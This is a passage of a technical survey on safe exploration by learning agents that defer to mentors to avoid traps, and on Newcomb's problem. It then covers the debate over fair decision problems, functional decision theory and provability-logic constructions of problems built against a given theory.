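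All these guarantees compare the agent only with what it can still attain from its present position, so an agent can satisfy them even when it is in a trap. Regret is stricter because it compares the agent with what was possible at the start. Leike and colleagues show that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that the discount meets some minor conditions.

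In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that falling into a trap is close to inevitable for exploring agents. If a strongly optimal agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, the highest possible, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to the agent or become inaccessible to it.

If an agent often passes a red button but presses it only five times in its life, its experience also fits an environment in which the sixth press brings the maximum reward forever. In that environment, the agent could get a value of 1 whenever it passed the button, but it always gets less, so it isn't strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. It must also try every finite computable plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance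 of surviving 500 presses is less than 1%.

Either the agent is destroyed or it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent acting in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself. Weakly optimal agents have the same problem with dangers that stay within reach for a fixed share of the time. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all explore enough to face this problem, even if their value approaches 1.

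The result depends on requiring an agent to perform well in every computable environment, however far-fetched. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and was bothered that there was no safe way to find out. A sensible child doesn't jump, and so gives up asymptotic optimality. AIXI may also decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their theorem. But that decision depends on AIXI's prior, so this kind of safety depends on how accurate the prior is.

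### Deferring to a mentor

Kosoy argues that avoiding traps requires prior knowledge, and that a person who can already do the task has that knowledge but may find it hard to write down. An agent can use this knowledge by sometimes letting the person act. In the example of the two doors, letting the person choose once is enough if they know which door is good.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Normally it takes the action that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions and their results. They prove that the probability of deferring shrinks to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They assume a computable environment, a planning horizon that doesn't keep growing, and a prior that gives the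 mentor's true policy some weight.

They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored better on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

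This makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still walk into a trap because it wrongly expects a reward there. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares what Mentee earns with what the mentor would earn from Mentee's current position. If neither would earn anything from inside the trap, Mentee still counts as matching the mentor.

Kosoy bounds regret measured from the very start, so falling into a trap counts as a failure. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and its advisor. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in each state. It can otherwise perform poorly, because the agent learns from it which actions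 are safe and then works out which of those are best. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the share of reward lost falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

The main limitation is that the number of states must be finite, whereas a robot outdoors may never see exactly the same scene twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) left open whether an agent could earn a high reward in a world with permanent mistakes while asking a mentor for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. The agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than time.

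Their agent asks its mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen before. This works only if what the agent learns in one state applies to similar states and the agent knows how to measure similarity. The guarantee is also weaker than Kosoy's in one respect, because it only ensures that the agent's performance approaches the mentor's, which may be far from the best possible.

Learning can also be very slow. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, the bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the bound on average regret per step shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on the average takes 16 times as many steps when $n = 1$ and about four million times as many when $n = 10$.

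## Newcomb's problem and the idea of a fair test

An agent stuck in a trap can do as well as possible from its present position and still have a large regret measured from the start. Something similar happens in Newcomb's problem, which has no trap. A predictor forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses, so the choice that pays best from the agent's present position isn't the one the richest agents make.

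The agent faces two boxes. A transparent one contains \$1,000, and an opaque one contains either \$1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

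### How the two standard theories choose

Suppose the predictor is right with probability $p$, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent that takes both boxes gets \$1,000 if the predictor is right and \$1,001,000 if it is wrong. The average payoffs in dollars are

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\quad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy $p$ is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses an accuracy of 99%, which gives averages of \$990,000 for taking one box and \$11,000 for taking both.

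An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an action by how good it would be to learn that it had taken that action. Taking one box would be evidence that the million is there, so the agent uses the averages above and takes one box.

Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it can cause. If $q$ is the probability that the million is in the box, the agent's choice can't change $q$. Taking only that box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$, so the agent takes both, whatever $q$ is.

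Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the causal reasoning more intuitive. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist deposited \$1 million in your account if they had predicted you would refuse the bill, and nothing otherwise. Refusing the bill now won't change your balance.

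### The argument from riches

One-boxers usually leave with \$1 million and two-boxers with \$1,000. Defenders of evidential decision theory therefore ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". David Lewis (1981) and Joyce (1999) endorsed this reply. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) quotes Joyce's story of Rachel, a two-boxer who admits that she would be better off if she were like Irene, a one-boxer. Rachel still thinks she chose correctly, because she envies Irene's options rather than Irene's choice.

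Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, supports the causal reply with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets \$1 million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets \$1,000. Blue becomes far richer, yet Blue throws away \$1,000 every month and Green never does. Wells argues that Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor works from a brain scan and looks for a property that one-boxers tend to have, it gives better opportunities to people with that property, just as the observer gives them to people with blue eyes. (Wells assumes that the agents remember nothing from month to month, which leaves aside what a learning agent would do.)

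Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation about which long runs one may compare. With the usual sums and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the averages are:

| How often the opaque box is full | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time, as for one-boxers | \$900,000 | \$901,000 |
| 10% of the time, as for two-boxers | \$100,000 | \$101,000 |

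The one-boxer in Gallow's conversation compares what one-boxers and two-boxers actually earn on average, which is \$900,000 and \$101,000 respectively. The two-boxer wants to compare only people in the same row, because they had the same opportunities, and in either row taking both boxes earns \$1,000 more.

Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that a fair comparison holds the circumstances equal, but they disagree about whether the contents of the opaque box are part of the circumstances. A causal theorist says they are, because the choice can't affect them. An evidential theorist counts them among the results, because the choice is evidence about them. Calling either comparison the fair one therefore assumes one of the two theories, so the argument that one-boxers end up richer can't settle the dispute.

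Ahmed questions what two-boxers mean by an opportunity. In examples that originated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person makes a choice unaided, but a hidden observer would have forced the same choice had the person been about to choose differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who defends two-boxing by pointing to unequal opportunities must say that certain opportunities exist even in these cases. Rachel faces a similar difficulty. She says that Irene could have had \$1,001,000, but if Irene had been someone who takes both boxes, the opaque one would almost certainly have been empty.

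Greene suggests asking what an experiment would vary. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the box constant, taking both boxes causes a gain of \$1,000. If the experimenter instead assigns people a decision theory before the predictor examines them, a theory that leads them to take one box causes a gain of nearly \$1 million. Both effects are causal, and they don't conflict, because the first is the effect of an act and the second is the effect of a decision theory. The second is the one that matters to someone designing an agent, while an agent already facing the boxes may care more about the first.

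The usual argument for taking both boxes rests on the principle that one should always take an action that does better whatever the facts outside one's causal control. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give counterexamples to this principle. They still defend taking both boxes, but on a different principle that links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

### Riches against evidential decision theory

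Gibbard and Harper also described a version in which the agent sees inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take the extra \$1,000. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find \$1 million in the box, and only 100 of those also take the thousand. Evidential and causal agents would both take it, because they already know what is in the opaque box. With a good predictor, both therefore end up poor, and only people willing to leave \$1,000 in plain sight get rich. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to conclude that leaving the money is rational, so they rejected the argument from riches. Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion and would leave the money.

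Wells points out that evidential agents would also pay as much as \$799,000 not to look in the opaque box before choosing. If they look, they'll take both boxes whatever they see, and with a 90% accurate predictor they'll average \$101,000. If they don't look, they'll take one box and average \$900,000. They'd still do better than causal agents, so this isn't yet an argument from riches against them.

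Wells therefore constructs a case in which a fair coin toss determines every agent's opportunities. Depending on the toss, a box contains either a check for \$6,000 or a bill for \$4,000. The agent must accept the box, but can either take it for free or pay \$3,000 for it. Taking it for free seems the obvious choice. A predictor has forecast which the agent will do and set a light accordingly. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast was "free", and off if the box holds the bill and the forecast was "pay". In the other two cases, another coin toss determines whether the light is on. The agent can look at the light for free or pay \$2,000 to avoid seeing it.

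If the predictor is perfect, an evidential agent calculates these averages:

| What the agent knows | Takes the box for free | Pays for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't seen the light | \$1,000 | −\$2,000 |
| Light is on | \$2,667 | \$3,000 |
| Light is off | −\$4,000 | −\$3,667 |

When the light is on, paying would prove that the box holds the check, because the light would be off if the box held the bill and the forecast was "pay". When the light is off, paying leaves some chance of a check, while taking the box for free would prove that it holds the bill. The agent would therefore pay for the box after looking, whether the light was on or off. Knowing this, it spends \$2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free, for an average net loss of \$1,000. A causal agent looks, ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains \$1,000 on average.

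*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, a reply to Wells, argues that the example can be read as any of four decision problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. The evidential agent's loss in the calculation above also depends on its inability to stick to a plan. If it could commit in advance to taking the box for free, it would look at no cost and do as well as the causal agent.

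### Paying an agent for being that agent

Causal agents have the same trouble with plans in the original problem. If they know in advance that they'll meet the predictor, they'll want to bind themselves to take one box, because doing so before the forecast causes the predictor to put the million in the box. Yudkowsky counts it against a decision theory if its followers would rather follow another one, but concedes that this can't be the whole test.

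In a case called the Alphabetical Box, a predictor puts \$1 million in box A only if it expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. An agent that chooses this way, an alphabetizer, takes box A and gets \$1 million. An agent that takes box A because it has worked out the consequences finds it empty. Any agent that could rewrite its own program beforehand would turn itself into an alphabetizer, but hardly anyone would conclude that alphabetical order is a sound basis for decisions.

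The same setup can penalize any decision theory. Suppose a predictor leaves the opaque box empty for followers of some theory Q and fills it for everyone else, regardless of what they will choose. Nobody has a reason to leave the \$1,000 behind, so everyone takes both boxes. Followers of Q get \$1,000, and everyone else gets \$1,001,000 for the same action.

Yudkowsky proposes that a fair test may depend on what an agent does or will do, but not on how it decides. In a "decision-determined" problem, the only property of the agent that can affect the outcome is what it chooses in decisions it actually faces at some point. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the agent affects the outcome only through its choice, once when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent chooses. The Alphabetical Box and the predictor that punishes followers of Q don't qualify.

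The condition applies to the rules, not to the record of results. Suppose everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. If B would cause only a day's illness in people with a certain gene, none of whom has taken it, then the rules make the outcome depend on the gene as well as the choice, even though the record doesn't show this.

Yudkowsky says that Nozick's original version breaks the condition, because Nozick adds in a footnote that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Somebody who takes one box after a coin toss then gets less than somebody who takes it after reflection. Whether this breaks the condition depends on what counts as a choice. If a policy can assign probabilities to actions, then taking one box for certain and taking one box with probability one half are different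 policies, and a test that treats them differently may still be fair.

Under a stricter condition, the rules can refer only to actions the agent has already taken. Yudkowsky calls such problems "action-determined" and agrees that no agent can outperform a causal one on them. On decision-determined problems, an agent that knows the rules can list the payoff for each possible choice and pick the highest. Since every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, this agent does as well as a causal one on action-determined problems.

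### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares build on this idea with functional decision theory. An agent that follows the theory chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything that computes or accurately models that procedure. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has such a model, so the agent takes one box.

Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory when an action is correlated with an outcome for some reason other than a model of the agent's decision. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion contains no model of its decision.

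Proponents of functional decision theory grant that no decision theory does best in every setting, since anyone can design a problem that penalizes agents specifically for using a given theory. They claim that functional decision theory appears to do at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem. They admit that fairness still needs a precise definition, because a game can respond only to actions and still be rigged against one theory.

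In one of their examples, a blackmailer has a secret that would cost the victim \$1 million if revealed. She predicts perfectly how the victim would respond, and demands \$1,000 only if she expects payment. Causal and evidential agents would pay once the demand arrived, so they receive it, while a functional agent would refuse and therefore never receives it. If the blackmailer sometimes sends the demand to a refuser by mistake, refusing is still better on average as long as this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases.

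### Who draws the line

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this standard of fairness is "tailored to" the theory it favors. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem fails it, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't influence. An evidential theorist can read "depends on" evidentially, and on that reading evidential agents often do best. The larger class of problems gives Yudkowsky a reason to prefer one line between fair and unfair problems to the other, but it doesn't show that the outcomes in the added problems measure rationality.

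The definition of a fair problem has also changed. Under the 2010 definition, the rules could refer only to decisions that the agent actually faces. A functional agent that never receives the blackmailer's demand never faces the decision to pay, yet its outcome depends on what it would have decided. The draft that Schwarz reviewed explicitly included such counterfactual behavior. Schwarz adds that if one compares agents after the demand has arrived, those who pay do better, losing \$1,000 instead of \$1 million.

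Whether a test is fair may also depend on how the predictor works. A predictor that simulates the agent's reasoning responds to the decision. But if the predictor looks for a brain property that merely accompanies one-boxing, as in Wells's version, the problem resembles the smoking lesion, and an agent following functional decision theory would have reason to take both boxes. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that the theory doesn't recommend one-boxing in most instances of Newcomb's problem.

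Another difficulty is that people can have good reasons to care how somebody reached a decision. Suppose two players can share \$10 if the second accepts the split the first proposes, and get nothing otherwise. The second player refuses \$1 from anyone who proposes it in the hope that she'll give in, because a reputation for refusing brings her better offers. But she accepts \$1 from a broken machine that can't propose anything else, because refusing wouldn't improve its offers. The machine earns \$9, while the bargainer earns nothing for the same proposal. This breaks the rule that equal actions must get equal outcomes, even though the second player is trying to earn as much as she can and isn't acting out of prejudice. A designer who expects an agent to meet many such players can't dismiss them as unfair.

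### Dispositions that pay

Yudkowsky's best evidence that predictors belong in a fair test is a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man stranded in the desert promises a driver a reward for a ride home. The man can't lie convincingly, and he never does what will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so both know he won't pay, and the driver leaves him in the desert. In Yudkowsky's version, the ride costs the driver \$20 and the reward is \$100. The driver just wants to make a profit and has no interest in rewarding irrationality.

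The driver doesn't need to read faces very well. If rescue is worth \$1 million to the man and the driver guesses correctly with probability $p$, a man who would pay gets $999{,}900\,p$ on average and a man who wouldn't gets $1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$. Being someone who pays is better once $p$ exceeds about 0.500025.

Parfit called a theory self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well as a result. He didn't think this proved such a theory false. Someone whose only aim is their own good may have reason to become a person who keeps promises even to their own disadvantage. The theory can imply that this change is rational even though keeping each such promise is irrational. This is close to Rachel's position.

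David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Greene quotes him, a disposition for making choices is rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. An action can then be rational because it comes from such a disposition, even if another action would benefit the person more at the time. Gauthier favored "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return, over "straightforward maximisers", who do whatever benefits them most at each step.

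Whether constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers depends on how well people can recognize one another. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Half the population are straightforward maximisers, who always defect. The other half are constrained maximisers, who recognize each other and cooperate 80% of the time they meet, and otherwise both defect. If constrained maximisers mistake a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator 20% of the time, they average 1.3 and the straightforward maximisers average 1.2. If they make that mistake 30% of the time, they average 1.25 and the straightforward maximisers average 1.3.

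Gauthier's criterion has no fairness condition. Taken literally, it would make choosing by alphabetical order rational for somebody who expected to meet the Alphabetical Box often enough. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that result by excluding the problem as unfair, so their argument depends heavily on which problems they count as fair.

Schwarz notes that Gauthier's proposal resembles functional decision theory, but would rather change what agents care about. A causal agent with enough pride refuses to pay a blackmailer because it would hate to give in, and one that cares about others cooperates with them for their sake. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it practically never arise in our world. Such situations may be less rare for software. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic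 Settings* describes an artificial agent whose programmers know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

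## Fair problems built against one decision theory

Proponents of functional decision theory claim an advantage only in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what an agent does and not on how it decides. In 2012, a writer under the pseudonym drnickbone described problems that appear to be fair but in which agents following one chosen theory still do badly. In each problem, a predictor has simulated an agent that follows that theory, and it uses the same simulation whichever agent faces the problem.

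These problems target timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT). Like an FDT agent, a TDT agent expects any accurate simulation of itself to make the same choice it does.

### Newcomb's boxes with a simulated player

One of the problems changes a single detail of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box still contains \$1,000, but the predictor has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, rather than examining the player. It put \$1 million in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. Every player knows this.

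A TDT agent therefore expects \$1,000 from taking both boxes and \$1 million from taking one, so it takes one. Any other agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box holds the million, and take both boxes for \$1,001,000. If the transparent box held \$999,000 instead, the other agent would get \$1,999,000 and the TDT agent would still get \$1 million.

The TDT agent can't do better by rewriting itself as a causal agent when it learns the rules, because the simulated agent would do the same and take both boxes, and the real agent would then find the opaque box empty.

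An agent can still do well when others outperform it. If the predictor simulates a causal agent instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box stays empty. No rival then outperforms the causal agent, but nobody gets more than \$1,000. In the TDT version, the million is available to rivals only because TDT agents leave the \$1,000 behind.

### Ten boxes

In drnickbone's main problem, one of ten numbered boxes contains \$1 million, and the player may take only one box. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it chose the lowest-numbered one.

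Suppose a TDT agent takes box $i$ with probability $q_i$. The ten probabilities sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10. The money is in the box with the smallest probability, so the agent's chance of winning is

$$\min_i q_i \le \tfrac{1}{10}$$

The TDT agent does best by giving every box the same probability. All ten boxes then tie, and the predictor puts the money in box 1. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning falls from 10% to 1%, while the other agent still always wins.

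Randomising is a good defence against a predictor that has to guess a particular choice. If a predictor simulates an agent once and puts the money in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent didn't take, an agent that tosses a coin wins half the time. No rival can do better, because the simulated toss also makes the money's location random. In the ten-box problem, however, the predictor responds to the agent's odds, which it can know without knowing what the agent will draw next, so the money is always in box 1 even though the agent's choice is random.

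If the predictor broke ties between boxes at random, a TDT agent that picked each box with equal probability would make the location of the money random, and nobody could win more than 10% of the time. Under the actual rule, a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can move the whole prize from one box to another. If the expected reward in each box instead varied continuously with those probabilities, then by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some set of probabilities would be a best response to the rewards it produces. A theory that chose those probabilities would do as well as any rival, but they might all do poorly. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a simulated player, the only such choice is to take both boxes every time, which leaves everyone with \$1,000.

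Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a theorem about a similar problem with $n$ boxes. The predictor knows the probability the player assigns to taking each box, and puts the reward in the lowest-numbered box whose probability is at most $1/n$. By its own estimate, the player therefore has at least a $1-1/n$ chance of choosing an empty box. The predictor places the reward separately for each player, so this holds for every player who is uncertain of its choice. Hoang points out that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI's framework doesn't allow rewards to depend on how likely AIXI was to act as it did.

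In drnickbone's problem, the money is in the same box whoever plays. For anyone who doesn't follow TDT, the game is just ten boxes with \$1 million in the first. The problem looks fair because two players who take the same box get the same amount.

Adding a harmless line to a TDT agent's code, so that the simulated agent is no longer an exact copy, helps only if the altered agent stops regarding the simulation as equivalent to itself. But TDT is meant to recognise equivalent computations even when their code differs.

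### A problem for any theory

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a simpler way to build a problem against any decision theory X, without simulations or many boxes. A player may take either a transparent box containing \$1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The player knows that the opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and contains \$2,000 if X doesn't.

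A theory may permit more than one choice, but Skalse assumes that it always permits at least one. That leaves three cases:

| What X permits | Contents of the opaque box | What a follower of X gets | What a rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | \$2,000 | \$1,000 | \$2,000, from the opaque box |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | \$0 | \$1,000, from the transparent box |
| Either box | Nothing | \$1,000 or \$0 | \$1,000, from the transparent box |

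If X tells its followers to toss a coin, it permits taking the opaque box, so that box is empty and they average \$500. If X leaves them free to choose, those who take the transparent box do as well as anyone, but following X doesn't guarantee this. One could refine X to require the transparent box in this problem, but the result is a new theory, and the recipe gives a new problem for it.

The recipe also covers theories whose advice depends on the player's prior. The organiser fills the opaque box only if the theory forbids players with a particular prior from taking it.

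### Did the followers of X choose badly?

Skalse first considers excluding the problem as unfair, but doubts that there is a principled reason to do so. The player can win, and the outcome depends only on which box the player takes. The organiser doesn't need to know which theory the player follows or to predict what the player will do. The organiser only has to work out what X permits, which followers of X must be able to do anyway. The causal theorist's usual complaint about Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers had better options, doesn't apply because the opaque box has the same contents for everyone.

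Two ways of scoring decision theories rank them differently. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares theories by the utility an agent would expect to get if we set its decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how much setting the theory would affect the prediction, which can range from determining it completely to having no effect. Skalse's problem resembles the case with no effect, because changing the player's theory doesn't change what is in the box. X loses to its rival by this standard.

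Proponents of functional decision theory suggest another comparison in a footnote. If a game punishes anyone who acts like a follower of theory X, we should compare how X does in that game with how a rival theory does in a matching game, which punishes anyone who acts like a follower of the rival. They don't know how to construct the matching game in general, but for Skalse's problem we only have to change the name of the theory in the rule. No theory's followers can average more than \$1,000 in the version built against them, so a theory that permits only the transparent box does as well as possible in this comparison.

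Fallenstein makes a related distinction between what would have happened if a different agent had taken the losing agent's place and what would have happened if the losing agent had chosen differently. A replacement who took the opaque box would have earned more than a follower of X who took the transparent one. But if X had permitted taking the opaque box, that box would have been empty, so followers of X who took it would have earned less.

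Skalse also replies that followers of X and followers of its rival face different problems, even though the boxes are identical. Someone who knows they follow X should expect the opaque box to be empty if they take it, while someone who follows the rival has no reason to expect this. The two agents have the same options and see the same things, but they assign different probabilities to what will happen, so the comparison is unfair if fairness requires agents with the same beliefs.

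This reply also applies to Newcomb's problem. Causal and evidential agents who know their own theories can predict their choices, and so infer what is in the opaque box. They therefore have different beliefs, and by the same reasoning would be facing different problems. Anyone who uses the reply to defend X would have to stop citing Newcomb's problem as a case where one theory outperforms another, at least among agents who know how they will choose.

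Finally, one could say that X is right to recommend the transparent box even though its rival gets more, just as buying a lottery ticket may be a mistake even if the ticket wins. Skalse notes that the analogy isn't exact, because a player in this problem has enough information to deduce what is in the box. And if both X and its rival choose correctly, the right choice depends on which theory the player follows. Skalse finds this hard to make sense of, and suspects it amounts to saying that the players face different problems.

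*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers one way to make sense of it, using a similar choice. A safe option pays 1/2, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the safe option in this problem and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical truth would know which option it was going to choose. If that were the safe option, it would know that the risky one paid 1 and would choose that instead. If it were the risky option, it would know that option paid 0 and would choose the safe one. No such agent can therefore exist, however much computing time it has.

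Their alternative is a standard for agents that face such choices repeatedly and state in each round how much they expect to earn. In the long run, an agent's estimates must not exceed its earnings on average. If a simple enough rule keeps predicting that following it will earn more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing that rule, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

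The rule "take the safe option and expect 1/2" always earns the expected 1/2. The agent can therefore expect less than 1/2 in only a finite number of rounds. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn about 1/2, which it can do only by taking the safe option almost every time. The rule "take the risky option and expect 1" earns nothing whenever the agent tests it, so the agent may reject it.

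By this standard, the agent learns only from the results of its own choices. If Skalse's problem is built against that agent's program, the opaque box is empty whenever the agent tries it. A different agent might try the opaque box in the same problem and find \$2,000. Both can be rational because they get different evidence from the same test. This supports Skalse's suspicion that the last two replies are nearly equivalent.

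### Statements about what arithmetic can prove

In the ten-box problem, the predictor simulates an agent that faces a problem whose set-up depends on the result of that same simulation. It isn't obvious from a description in words that this makes sense, and the terms "decision theory" and "fair" are also vague. Benja Fallenstein removed these doubts by stating a version of drnickbone's argument in provability logic.

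Provability logic is a tool for studying what theories of arithmetic can express about their own proofs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). It adds one symbol, $\Box$, to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". If $A$ is a statement, $\Box A$ means that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove $A$. PA is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can also express statements about what computer programs do.

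A statement in this logic can refer to itself. *A primer on provability logic* explains that if a statement $p$ is defined by an equation in which $p$ occurs only inside boxes, the equation has a solution. A computer program can find this solution, called a fixed point, and it is unique in the sense that PA can prove any two solutions equivalent.

For example, the equation $p \leftrightarrow \neg\Box p$ defines a statement that is true exactly when PA can't prove it. Its solution is $\neg\Box\bot$, where $\bot$ stands for a contradiction, so $p$ is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. The equation $p \leftrightarrow \Box p$ defines a statement that is true exactly when PA can prove it. By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if $A$ is provable, then $A$ is true", it can also prove $A$, so the solution is "true". The rule doesn't cover the equation $p \leftrightarrow \neg p$, which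 has no solution, because $p$ isn't inside a box there.

Fallenstein uses this to describe agents and the problems they face. A decision problem is a program with a gap for an agent, and a decision theory is a program with a gap for a problem. The problem may run the agent. The agent can't also run the problem, because the two programs would call each other forever. It can use only what PA proves about the problem, so every reference to the problem in the agent's formulas is inside a box. The fixed-point result then ensures that each theory takes exactly one action in each problem and gets exactly one outcome.

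A problem $P$ is fair, or extensional, if any two agents $a$ and $b$ that take the same action get the same outcome:

$$(a \leftrightarrow b) \rightarrow (P(a) \leftrightarrow P(b))$$

It is provably fair if this condition can be proved in provability logic. Any problem that uses the agent only by running it qualifies. Newcomb's problem also qualifies if the predictor runs the agent once to fill the boxes and the agent then runs again to choose.

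Problems that depend on what PA can prove about the agent may not be fair. Suppose one agent always goes left, while another goes left if PA is consistent and right otherwise. Both in fact go left, but PA can't prove this about the second agent, because by Gödel's theorem it can't prove its own consistency. A problem that gives a prize only if PA can prove the agent goes left would treat them differently.

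### Fallenstein's construction

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and that the best outcome is gold and the next best is silver. To build a problem against a theory $T$, Fallenstein starts with a rule $F(a,b)$ that gives gold if the actions $a$ and $b$ differ and silver if they are the same.

The next step is to find out what $T$ would do if its own action appeared in both places. This action, $B$, must satisfy

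$$B \leftrightarrow T(F(B,B))$$

The equation looks circular, but $T$ refers to the problem only inside boxes, so there is a fixed point. The finished problem keeps $B$ as the second action and leaves the first open for whoever is playing:

$$P(a) = F(a, B)$$

When $T$ faces this problem, it takes action $B$, so it gets silver. An agent that takes any other action gets gold. If $B$ is "left", a program that always goes right gets gold without any reasoning. The problem is provably fair because it only compares the player's action with a fixed one. Fallenstein calls it the "evil" problem for $T$.

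The agents in this construction are deterministic. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said that the difficulty would disappear if an agent could randomise in a way that its environment couldn't observe. Fallenstein replied that drnickbone had already covered this case, since the predictor in the ten-box problem only needs to know the agent's odds of choosing each box.

### When modal UDT is optimal

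Updateless decision theory (UDT) judges an action by how well things would go if the agent's program chose it. Modal UDT, which Vladimir Slepnev formulated in provability logic, does this by searching for proofs. The agent starts with the best outcome and goes through its actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action for which Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If there is no such action, it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes the first action in the order by default. No computer can carry out this search in full, because the agent would have to determine when no proof exists.

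In its own evil problem, modal UDT can prove that its action will always match $B$, so it will get silver whatever it does. It finds no proof that going left or right leads to gold. It then finds that going left is enough to get silver, so it goes left. The program that always goes right gets gold.

Fallenstein proved that adding suitable true axioms makes modal UDT optimal in any provably fair problem. A fair problem is in effect a table that lists one outcome for each action. The agent may not be able to derive this table from PA alone, so Fallenstein adds the correct table as an axiom. For the evil problem above, the added axiom is that a program that always goes left gets silver and one that always goes right gets gold.

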